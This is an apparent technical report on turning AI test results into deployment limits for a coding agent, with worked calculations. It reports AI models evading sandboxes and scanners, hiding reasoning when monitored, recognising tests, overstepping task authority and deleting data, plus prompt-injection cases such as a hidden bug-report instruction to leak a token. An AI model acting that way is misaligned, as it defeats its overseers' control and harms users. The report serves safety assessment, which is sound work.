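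A developer can't correct for evaluation awareness with a fixed factor, because the factor needed varies widely between tests. In a worst-case calculation, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises tests as often as GPT-5.2's copy did. The lowest recognition rate among the traditional tests was 98.89%, which leaves only 1.11% of tasks to reveal how the model really behaves. The model would also mistake 5.38% of real conversations for tests and behave well in them, so its real rate of misbehaviour would be 94.62 / 1.11, or about 85, times the measured rate. The factor is about 1,350 for a set of mathematics problems, where the copy recognised 99.93% of the records, but 1.0 for the replayed conversations. If the model recognises every test, it never fails one, and no factor can recover the real rate.

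These factors are extreme because the assumption is extreme, but the correction is also unstable. The two recognition rates differ by only about one percentage point, yet the resulting factors differ 16-fold. A developer worried about evaluation awareness will therefore gain more from making its tests realistic than from choosing a larger F.

Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because an agent can investigate its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported running an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

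Reading a model's reasoning may also become a less reliable way to detect evaluation awareness. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when it was aware of being monitored. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI reports even more signs of evaluation awareness in the later GPT-6.2 Astra. A fall in a model's mentions of testing could therefore mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the model writes down less of what it detects.

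Test awareness can also undermine several tests at once. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal. Ten clean results would then be little better than one. Choosing the lowest limit from several tests doesn't protect against this, because every test may be too reassuring for the same reason.

### A laboratory trial with novices

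Written biology tests are a proxy for the risk that a novice will use an AI model to make a dangerous virus, a harm researchers can't observe directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) checked part of the link between the tests and the harm with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

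The participants worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their only instruction was safety training and an introduction to language models. They used harmless materials to attempt a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

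Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Yet Hong and colleagues say that leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. ChatGPT agent's score on laboratory protocols that July was weaker, but Hong and colleagues chose their models for high scores on written tests. They planned the trial assuming that access to the models would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted a rise from 12% to 27%.

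Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The written tests use precise questions that experts wrote, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also requires manual skills that are easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The participants may also not have used the models well, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to one. But those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

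The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The completion rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the novices' chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With a completion rate of 6.6% in the internet group, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

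Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Its members were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

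A developer can't derive a reliable conversion factor from this trial. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in the DNA task, so the relation between written skill and practical help varied by task. The trial also used models from mid-2025, the last of which became available during its final week. AI companies have since released considerably more capable models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from leading models. The trial is good evidence that a high written score alone doesn't establish a large practical effect, but it doesn't justify raising a limit for a 2026 model.

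### A test harsher than the release

A test can also overstate the risk of a release. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether the model would exceed the authorised scope of a cybersecurity task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity. AISI also simulated all tool calls, so the model could not reach any real network. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain (software that other programs depend on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

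The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks outsiders in normal use, because most users don't give it tasks like these and the released version has its classifiers switched on. A developer could correct for both differences if it could measure them. If, hypothetically, 1 task in 10,000 offered a similar opportunity and the classifiers missed 1 attack in 100, the rate in deployment would be 29.2% × 1/10,000 × 1/100, or about 1 attack in 3.4 million tasks. But this estimate depends on the classifiers continuing to work as well as they did in testing.

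AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were not real. This might have made it more willing to attack, or more careful because it suspected a test. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. Switching off the classifiers makes the test harsher in one respect, but it doesn't guarantee that 29.2% is an upper bound for a model without them.

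Comparing the two models avoids some of these problems, since both were tested without their classifiers. Astra's rate in the simulation was 4.6 times Sol's. But OpenAI reports that in a replay of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be correct, because they concern different behaviour in different situations, but they can't both stand for the same deployment risk. Converting AISI's rates to OpenAI's flags would require a factor about nine times as high for Sol as for Astra.

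In the Zero Energy test, some differences from real attacks made the task easier and others may have made it harder. The models' safeguards were off, no security team responded to the intrusion, some of Windows' built-in protections were disabled, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. The simulated network also lacked the old and forgotten systems found in many real companies, which often give attackers a way in. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. A developer can't tell whether the test was easier or harder than a real attack overall until it knows how much each difference matters.

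### Judging whether a test is equivalent

For setting a limit, a test is equivalent to a deployment if the test result changes with the deployment's rate of harm in a way the developer can estimate. The two don't have to look alike. The developer can check this in three steps, although no published standard for initial deployment limits prescribes them in this form.

The developer first writes down the causal path from the behaviour in the test to the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for cyberattacks. The developer starts with a risk model that specifies an attacker, a method and a target, derives proxy tasks from it, and then chooses how to test the AI model on those tasks. In the template, the claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world is separate and needs its own evidence from experts or baseline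 experiments. The paper also lists "defeaters", specific ways the argument could fail.

For the coding agent, the path to harm might begin with a vague request. The agent mistakes a needed file for a disposable one, has permission to delete it, and does so when no backup exists. The developer can then check whether the test contains each part of this path. If every file in the test folders is disposable, the agent cannot make the mistake, and a clean result is no evidence that it would avoid this harm in deployment. This check includes reading the records of individual runs. AISI reviews such records by hand for its published capability results, to catch cheating that would inflate the scores.

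Next, the developer checks whether past test scores predicted past outcomes. It should compare changes as well as levels, since a test can be roughly right for every model and still miss each improvement or deterioration. The past results also have to cover the kind of change the developer is about to make. Williams and colleagues, for example, tested their replays only on fairly similar models. Results from agents that could only read files don't show that the test works for an agent that can delete them.

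The third step is a bridging study, a small study under conditions much closer to the deployment. The term comes from drug regulation, where a company with trial results from one region runs a further study in another region to see whether the results carry over. An AI developer could give the agent to its own staff for 300 real tasks and hold every deletion until a person approves it. Unauthorised deletions are too rare to measure in 300 tasks, so the developer would count a more common event that can lead to one, such as an attempt to delete a file outside the assigned folder.

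Suppose the agent made such attempts in 2% of test tasks. The developer would expect about six in the bridging study:

| Attempts in 300 real tasks | Causes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Same as in the test | The test is roughly right, and c is probably below 2.2 |
| 25 | Same as in the test | The test understates the rate, and c is about 4 |
| 7 | Mostly shared drives, which the test lacked | The rates match by coincidence, and the test is not equivalent |

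In the first row, 2.2 is the 95% upper bound on the real rate divided by the rate in the test. The third row shows why the developer has to look at the causes of failures as well as how many there are. If the agent fails for a reason that the test doesn't cover, the next version could do better in the test and worse on shared drives.

Attempts, the more common event, are only a surrogate for deletions, so the developer has to confirm that a fairly constant proportion of attempts lead to deletions. A bridging study is also much harder to run for misuse. The trial by Hong and colleagues was in effect a bridging study between written tests and laboratory work. It took eight weeks and could use only harmless materials, and the upper end of its confidence interval was still more than ten times the lower end.

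Goemans and colleagues would be sceptical of calculating a number for severe risks. They chose a qualitative threshold for their template because linking test results to a quantitative one would suggest more rigour than the evidence supports. Their objection is strongest for novel cyberattacks, where nobody can list the relevant causal paths in advance, and weaker for accidental deletions. But no test will match a deployment perfectly, and a developer that demands a perfect match will never release anything. The remaining differences matter only if they could change the limit by more than F allows.

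If the test fails any of these checks, the developer should stop using it to justify the permission. The developer could instead let the coding agent suggest deletions without carrying them out, or have it move files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them. The harm then no longer depends on the agent's unknown failure rate, as long as the restriction works and the developer has tested it.

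The alternative is to allow only as much use as would be tolerable if the agent failed on every task. If hourly backups ensure that each failure destroys at most one hour of a user's work, and the developer can accept a total loss of 40 hours, it can allow 40 tasks without knowing the failure rate. If each failure could cause a harm too severe to accept even once, the developer can allow no tasks.

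## A complete calculation for a coding agent

A hypothetical company wants to release a coding agent to its first outside customers for one month. It has run three tests and must decide how many tasks to allow. The test results are invented, but published studies offer a rough check on the assumptions behind them. The company accepts one harmful event in the month (B = 1) and uses a safety factor of 5, the upper end of the usual error in OpenAI's replay forecasts.

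### Defining the event

The harmful event is an unauthorised action that can be completely undone, such as rewriting a settings file the customer never mentioned. The company has to define "unauthorised" and "undone" precisely enough for two reviewers to count the same events.

For the first, the company can borrow from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper counts an action if the user's request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a location listed in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys. Actions the agent only considered don't count. The company uses the part about changes and sets a separate budget for sensitive reads, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

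A broader definition of a harmful event could make the limit too low to be useful. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, agents created unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. If the company counted every such file as a harmful event and its agent created them as often, the formula would allow less than one task.

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on its effects. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only on Slack. After an hour, it found a weakness in its sandbox and also posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The company therefore counts an event as reversible only if a reviewer confirms that the customer's files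 have been restored and that nothing left the customer's systems.

### The three test results

| Test | Result | Upper bound p | Conversion factor c | Converted rate (c × p) | Limit N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past tasks | 3 events in 60,000 | 12.9 per 100,000 tasks | 1 | 12.9 per 100,000 | about 1,550 |
| 2. Simulated tasks | 0 events in 3,000 | 100 per 100,000 tasks | 1 | 100 per 100,000 | about 200 |
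| 3. Attacks | 12 successes in 400 | 4.9% per attack | 1/10,000 | 0.49 per 100,000 | about 41,000 |

In Test 1, the company replays 60,000 tasks that its employees gave to an earlier agent, half as many as Williams and colleagues replayed at OpenAI. With three failures, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 7.75, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.75/60,000, or 12.9 per 100,000. The company expects customers' tasks to resemble its employees' tasks, so it sets c to 1. The limit is 1 / (5 × 1 × 0.000129), or about 1,550 tasks.

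An observed rate of 5 per 100,000 is far lower than the rates in published benchmarks. *SNARE* (2026) reports that agents overstepped their authority on 19.51% of harmless requests. Benchmarks like this one use scenarios built to give the agent an opportunity to overstep, which most ordinary tasks don't offer, so the company couldn't use such a rate with a c of 1.

Test 2 covers kinds of work that customers will request but employees rarely do. The agent completes 3,000 independent simulated tasks without an event, so the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 100 per 100,000, and the limit is 200 tasks.

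Before relying on this clean result, the company should check how it worded the simulated requests. Qu and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code the same scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. The agent never overstepped when the paragraph was included, but it overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios (apparently 13 of 76, from the reported statistics) when it was left out. A clean result on 76 tasks gives an upper bound of 3.9%, which would have been far too low for users who don't spell out what is allowed. If the simulated requests in Test 2 contain such a paragraph and customers' requests don't, the company should rewrite the simulated requests and run the test again.

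Test 3 measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. The company tries 400 different attacks, each asking for an unauthorised but reversible change, and 12 succeed. The shortcut from Test 1 gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the success rate per attack (the exact figure is 4.8%).

The 400 attacks need to be different because repeating one adds little information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation that included three Claude models in auto mode, where an automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The evaluation used 72 attack scenarios, each tried ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in this mode. The upper bound is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts count as independent, but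 4.1% if only the 72 scenarios do. In the same evaluation, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's comparable setting, so the invented 3% is within the range of published results.

To convert Test 3, the company assumes that at most 1 in 10,000 tasks will contain an attack, so c is 1/10,000 and the limit is about 41,000 tasks. Although Test 3 has by far the highest failure rate before conversion, its limit is the least restrictive.

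### How common attacks are

Two large surveys provide some evidence for the assumption of 1 in 10,000. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub for text that people can't see but an agent would read. They found 43 attacks, or about 1 in 3.3 million items. At that rate, an agent would have to read about 330 randomly chosen items per task for 1 task in 10,000 to contain an attack.

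The risk is higher on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) confirmed hidden or visible instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 1 in 124,000. At that rate, an agent that opens a dozen random pages per task would meet such instructions in about 1 task in 10,000. Many of these instructions are meant to protect a site's content or detect bots, so they are not attacks as the company defines them.

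However, an agent that handles public bug reports for a well-known project could face many more attacks than average, because agents don't read pages at random and attackers choose their targets. More than half of the GitHub attacks were aimed at agents that a project's own maintainers use, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields. One attack, hidden in an ordinary-looking bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project, instructed the project's duplicate-sorting agent to copy an access token to a place where later steps could leak it. The GitHub survey also missed attacks written in plain view.

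The figure of 1 in 10,000 is probably cautious for an agent that works mostly on private code, but the company has no good basis for using it if the agent reads public bug reports or browses the web in every task.

### From three limits to one

Test 2 sets the limit, at 200 tasks, only because it is the smaller test. The agent completed its 3,000 tasks without an event, but it would have a 68% chance of doing so even if the true rate were as high as Test 1's upper bound. The result therefore isn't evidence that customers' unfamiliar work is more dangerous, or that it is safe.

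The company can release the agent with a limit of 200 tasks or extend Test 2. After about 23,200 tasks in total without an event, Test 2 would stop setting the limit. If the company extends it to 30,000 tasks and still finds no event, Test 2's limit rises to 2,000, and Test 1 sets the limit at 1,550.

Keeping the lower limit is safer than pooling the two tests, which would give three events in 90,000 tasks and support about 2,320 tasks. The two results don't conflict, because at Test 1's observed rate, 30,000 tasks would produce no event 22% of the time. But the company created Test 2 because the two kinds of work differ, and it doesn't yet know what mix of them customers will bring.

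Customers will also face attacks, which the replayed tasks did not contain. Mistakes and attacks are separate causes of the same harm, so the company adds their converted rates. The total is 12.9 + 0.49, or 13.4 per 100,000, and the limit falls from about 1,550 to about 1,490 tasks.

### How the limit changes with the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the extended version of Test 2. In every row, Test 2 alone would allow more tasks than Test 1.

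| Assumption | Limit from Test 1 alone | Limit from attacks alone | Limit from both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,550 | 41,000 | 1,490 |
| Reviewers count a fourth event in Test 1 | 1,310 | 41,000 | 1,270 |
| The automated check misses 17% of events in Tests 1 and 2 | 1,280 | 41,000 | 1,250 |
| Customers' tasks go wrong three times as often as the replay (c = 3) | 520 | 41,000 | 510 |
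| F = 21 | 370 | 9,800 | 355 |
| Every attack succeeds | 1,550 | 2,000 | 870 |
| 1 task in 100 contains an attack | 1,550 | 410 | 325 |

The 17% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that the automated check let through that share of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A company that counts events with a similar check is likely to make the same mistake, because its definition of an event also depends on what the user authorised. Correcting for this changes the limit by less than a fifth.

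The safety factor matters much more. An F of 21 would cover the largest error in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, and it lowers the Test 1 limit to about 370 tasks. If a delay of a month or so would do the company little harm, the larger factor is easier to defend for a new kind of agent. A factor of 5 is also defensible if harm is reversible and supervision is close, but the company should choose the factor before it sees the limit each one gives.

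The share of tasks that contain an attack is the assumption most likely to be wrong by a large factor. If the true share is a hundred times the company's estimate, attacks alone would limit the release to 410 tasks, and they would replace Test 1 as the result that sets the limit. They would start to set the limit at a much lower share, about 1 task in 380. With a share of 1 in 100 and an F of 21, the limit would fall to 77 tasks.

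By contrast, measuring the success rate of attacks more precisely would hardly help. Even if every attack succeeded, the limit based on attacks alone would be 2,000 tasks, as long as only 1 task in 10,000 contained an attack. The company would do better to measure how often its agent reads text written by outsiders. If only 1 task in 1,000 involves such text, at most 1 in 1,000 can contain an attack of this kind.

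The company can also reduce the exposure directly by removing hidden comments from the GitHub content the agent reads. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the GitHub attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but no model carried out any once the hidden comments were removed. This precaution is easy to add, but it doesn't protect against instructions in visible text.

### If the action can't be undone

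Now suppose the harm is the permanent loss of a customer's only copy of its data. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 example in which an agent running in the coding tool Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored on the same volume.

None of the three events in Test 1 was irreversible, so the replay had no permanent losses in 60,000 tasks. The upper bound on their rate is 1 in 20,000. With B = 1 and F = 5, the formula would allow 4,000 tasks, more than twice as many as Test 1 allows for the reversible harm. The limit is higher for the worse harm because that harm is rarer and B = 1 makes one event of either kind equally acceptable.

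The company therefore has to lower B. The limit is four tasks if it accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a permanent loss during the first month, and 40 if it accepts 1 in 100. The right choice depends on how bad the loss would be and whether the customer has agreed to the risk, so it can't be determined by testing. To justify 1,550 tasks at a 1 in 1,000 risk, the company would need to replay about 23 million tasks without a loss.

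The safety factor of 5 is also harder to defend, because it comes from forecasts of misbehaviour common enough to measure, and nobody knows whether forecasts of much rarer failures are equally accurate.

Asking customers to approve each dangerous command would add little protection. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval, and only 13.6% rejected it. If customers were equally inattentive, the limit would rise from four tasks to 4.6. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, which would raise the limit to about 36. The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects, but even if the 89% figure were exact, the release would be very small.

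A better solution is to make the loss reversible with backups that the agent can't reach. Once the company has shown that it can restore data from them, a deletion becomes an event of the first kind, and the original budget applies again. Backups can't undo a leak of secrets, so the company has to keep secrets away from the agent or prevent the agent from sending data outside.

### The record for a reviewer

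A reviewer should be able to recalculate the limit and challenge each input without asking the company what it meant. For the release with reversible harm, the record could look like this:

| Item | Entry | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | Unauthorised change that a reviewer has confirmed can be completely undone; B = 1 for the first month | Borderline cases, and whether two people count the same events |
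| Data | 3 events in 60,000 replayed tasks; 0 in 30,000 simulated tasks; 12 successes in 400 attacks | Whether the company reports every run, how it worded the requests, and how many events its check misses |
| Upper bound | 12.9 and 10 per 100,000 tasks; 4.9% per attack (95%, one-sided) | Whether the tasks and attacks are independent |
| Conversion | c = 1 for both sets of tasks; 1/10,000 for attacks | Evidence that customers' work resembles the tests, and records of what the agent reads |
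| Safety factor | F = 5, chosen before the results | Why 5 is enough, and the limit at F = 21 |
| Governing result | Test 1, with attacks added: 1,490 tasks | The limits from the other tests, including any the company discarded |
| Findings that void the limit | A new model, framework, tool or permission; an event that can't be undone; an attack in more than 1 task in 10,000; a kind of failure that no test covered | Who looks for these findings, and who can stop the release |

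The company has to repeat the tests if it replaces the framework, which is the software that connects the model to its tools and determines which actions need approval, even though it might regard the change as a routine update. Qu and colleagues found that the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the framework. A safety factor of 5 would not cover that 25-fold difference. In *SNARE*, the framework accounted for 56.1% of the variation in how often agents overstepped.

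A new kind of failure voids the limit even if it causes no harm, because it shows that the tests left out a route to the event. In one task, for example, a scanner blocked an access token that OpenAI's long-running model was trying to use. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so the scanner did not detect it. After incidents like this, which its existing tests had not captured, OpenAI paused internal access. It restored limited access only after it had built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. If the hypothetical company's agent did the same on its tenth task, the calculation would no longer be valid for the other 1,480.

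## Applying the limit and deciding when to raise it

The calculation gave the coding agent a limit of 1,490 tasks for the first month. The company now has to enforce that limit and decide in advance what it will do when the month ends or if something goes wrong.

### Turning the number into rules

The formula gives a total cap on tasks. The company needs other rules to keep those tasks similar to the ones it tested. For a first month with 50 customers, the rules could look like this:

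| Rule | Setting | How use could still exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Total cap | 1,490 tasks | Staff run tasks that bypass the counter |
| Cap per account | 60 tasks | One customer opens several accounts |
| Running time | 30 minutes per task | The agent saves notes and resumes in the next task |
| Copies | One per task | The agent starts further copies itself |
| Tools | No web browsing and no access to backups | A customer connects the agent to another tool |
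| Vetted users | Companies whose identity the developer has checked | A customer shares its login |

One central counter has to keep the total, and it should count tasks when they start. If it counts only finished tasks and 200 are still running when the total reaches 1,490, the month will end with 1,690 tasks.

A customer can get around a per-account cap by splitting work across accounts, so someone who opens ten accounts gets 600 tasks instead of 60. The total cap still limits the expected number of accidents, but an attacker who needs only 300 answers can get them from five accounts. Each copy of an agent should also count as a task. Otherwise, if one task can start 20 copies, use can be 20 times what the company intended.

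Checking customers' identities makes splitting harder. A developer can also look for abuse visible only across several conversations, as OpenAI does for high-risk users of GPT-6 Astra.

*SAGE* (2026) proposes a control system for generative AI that could enforce such rules in software. Each class of user has a budget for requests, text, simultaneous sessions and tools. A release record lists the exact model, its tools, the accepted risks and an expiry date. Separate security and safety approvers must sign the record, and the model stays offline if any check fails.

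The company also needs a stopping rule. It might pause all tasks after the first harmful event until it understands the cause, and end the release after the second. One event is within the budget, but at the rates observed in the tests, such a month would have only about an 8% chance of at least one event and about a 0.3% chance of two or more. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, recommends automatic triggers for undoing a release, such as alerts about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool use.

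A stopping rule works only if the company notices an event before customers reach the limit. If customers spread the 1,490 tasks evenly, they run about 50 a day. At that rate, if the company takes a week to discover a wrongly changed file, about 350 more tasks will have run. Without a daily cap, customers could use the whole limit on the first day, and the rule may stop nothing.

Monitoring can also stop a single task. OpenAI checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action, while a task running through the API simply stops. Stopping the task is safer if users approve requests as readily as Anthropic's paid testers did.

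### Restrictions on models in 2026

In 2026, AI companies restricted their most capable models mainly by choosing who could use them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would soon release Astra, it limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to expand access for defensive work later through the Daybreak Blue programme. It also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk.

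Limiting access matters because models don't always refuse forbidden requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to obtain forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. People who are refused can try again. OpenAI has other protections behind the refusals, but limiting access to a small group of known testers means fewer people can try at all.

Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*).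 Anthropic said general release would require much stronger safeguards against misuse, which it had not yet built, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

OpenAI limited internal use of the long-running model that had evaded its sandbox and a scanner. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In July, several weeks after restoring access, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

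None of these accounts includes a calculation that uses test results to set a number of users, tasks or hours. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers can use Astra's advanced features. Anthropic gives the number of organisations but doesn't explain why it added 150 instead of 50 or 500. The companies may have made such calculations without publishing them.

The EU Code's example of gradually expanding access beyond vetted users also leaves companies to decide how much monitoring evidence justifies how large an expansion. The European Commission lists possible sources for this evidence, including user feedback, anonymous reports, rewards for finding flaws, and records of usage violations.

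### Limits on testing and internal use

A cap on customers' tasks doesn't prevent harm during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. A misconfiguration at an outside evaluator had let the models reach the internet, and Anthropic had deliberately switched off their cyber safeguards for the tests. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also began during an evaluation.

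Testing can involve far more use than the release. The coding agent's developer replayed 60,000 tasks to justify allowing 1,490 in the first month. If the agent had been able to reach outside systems during the replay, the tests would have created about 40 times the first month's exposure. Tests with real tools or internet access therefore need their own harm budget, permissions and stopping rule.

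Internal use needs the same treatment. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic has also said that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the evaluation incidents.

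After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the runs one workload at a time. It also turned the incident into a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the simulated tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on how often Astra would try it.

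### Why a clean first stage is not enough

Suppose the first stage ends without a harmful event. With a harm budget and a conversion factor of 1, the company allowed N = 1 / (F × p) tasks. By the rule of three, N clean tasks give a new upper bound of:

3 / N = 3 × F × p

When the company set the limit of N tasks, it assumed that the real failure rate was at most F × p, the rate at which N tasks would cause one event on average. If all N tasks are clean, the upper bound they give on the failure rate is three times as high. For the coding agent, the company assumed a rate of at most 67 per 100,000 tasks, but 1,490 clean tasks show only that the rate is probably below about 200 per 100,000. If the company set its next limit from this result alone, it would have to cut the limit to about 500 tasks, even without a safety factor.

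More testing before release doesn't change this ratio, because it lowers p and raises N in proportion. A smaller budget makes the ratio worse, because the company allows fewer tasks and so learns less from them. With a budget of 1 in 100, the new bound would be 300 times the assumed rate.

A clean month is still weak evidence in the agent's favour. A month would be clean 37% of the time if the real rate were 67 per 100,000, and 92% of the time at the rates observed in the tests. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now give the higher rate a probability of 28%.

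Enough clean use can justify a higher limit. After three clean months, the company would have 4,470 tasks, enough to support another 1,490 without counting the earlier tests. After that, each month's limit could be a third of all the tasks so far, which gives about 1,990 in the fifth month and 2,650 in the sixth. This schedule has no safety factor, so it works only if the model, tools and customers stay the same.

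### Evidence that can justify a higher limit

If the company replays another 60,000 tasks without an event, the upper bound from the replay falls to 6.5 per 100,000 and the limit rises to about 2,880, including the allowance for attacks. The simulated tasks would also have to reach about 46,000 without an event, or they would set a lower limit. More replays of employees' tasks won't show whether customers' tasks are similar, but the company could replay customers' tasks from the first month if they agree.

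The company can treat actual use as a larger bridging study by counting the agent's attempts to change files outside its assigned folder. Researchers on self-driving cars call such measures leading indicators. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating the reliability of machine-learning components, lists near misses among the evidence for safety claims. Suppose the agent made 1,200 attempts in the 60,000 replayed tasks (2%), and 3 of them led to a harmful event. The company would then expect about 30 attempts in 1,490 real tasks.

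If the company counts 30 attempts, the rate in real use is probably at most 1.4 times the rate in the replay. The safety factor of 5 mainly covered errors in the conversion. If the company had decided beforehand that such a close match would allow a factor of 3, the limit would rise from 1,490 to about 2,490. If it counts 90 attempts, c is about 3, and the limit should fall to 510 even though nobody has been harmed.

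As in any bridging study, the company also has to read the records of the attempts to check what caused them and how often they could lead to harm. Counting harmful events probably won't reveal a change in the share of attempts that cause one. That share was 1 in 400 in the replay, but even if it rose to 1 in 100 with customers, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no harmful event in 30 attempts.

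The company can also compare forecasts with observed rates for many kinds of misbehaviour, as Williams and colleagues did after the release of GPT-5.4. If most forecasts are close, the company has a reason to trust the replay's forecasts for events too rare to check. A month of 1,490 tasks allows only a rough comparison. Behaviour that occurs in 1 task in 150 should appear about ten times in that month, and a count of ten is consistent with a true rate between about half and nearly twice the observed rate.

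### Adding clean use to earlier confidence

Bayesian inference can combine a clean first stage with what the company already believed. It normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the release, and few companies could justify one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

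Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use past safe operation to decide how quickly to expand a fleet of self-driving vehicles. In their simplest version, the assessor states only the probability that the vehicle's design has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. Suppose that probability is 67%, the first stage had no mishaps, and the company wants to run the same number of tasks in the next stage. In the worst case, the remaining 33% of the probability is all on a single failure rate, which gives a 45% chance of completing one stage without a mishap.

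- The chance of a clean first stage was 67% + 33% × 45%, or about 82%.
- The chance of two clean stages was 67% + 33% × 45% × 45%, or about 74%.
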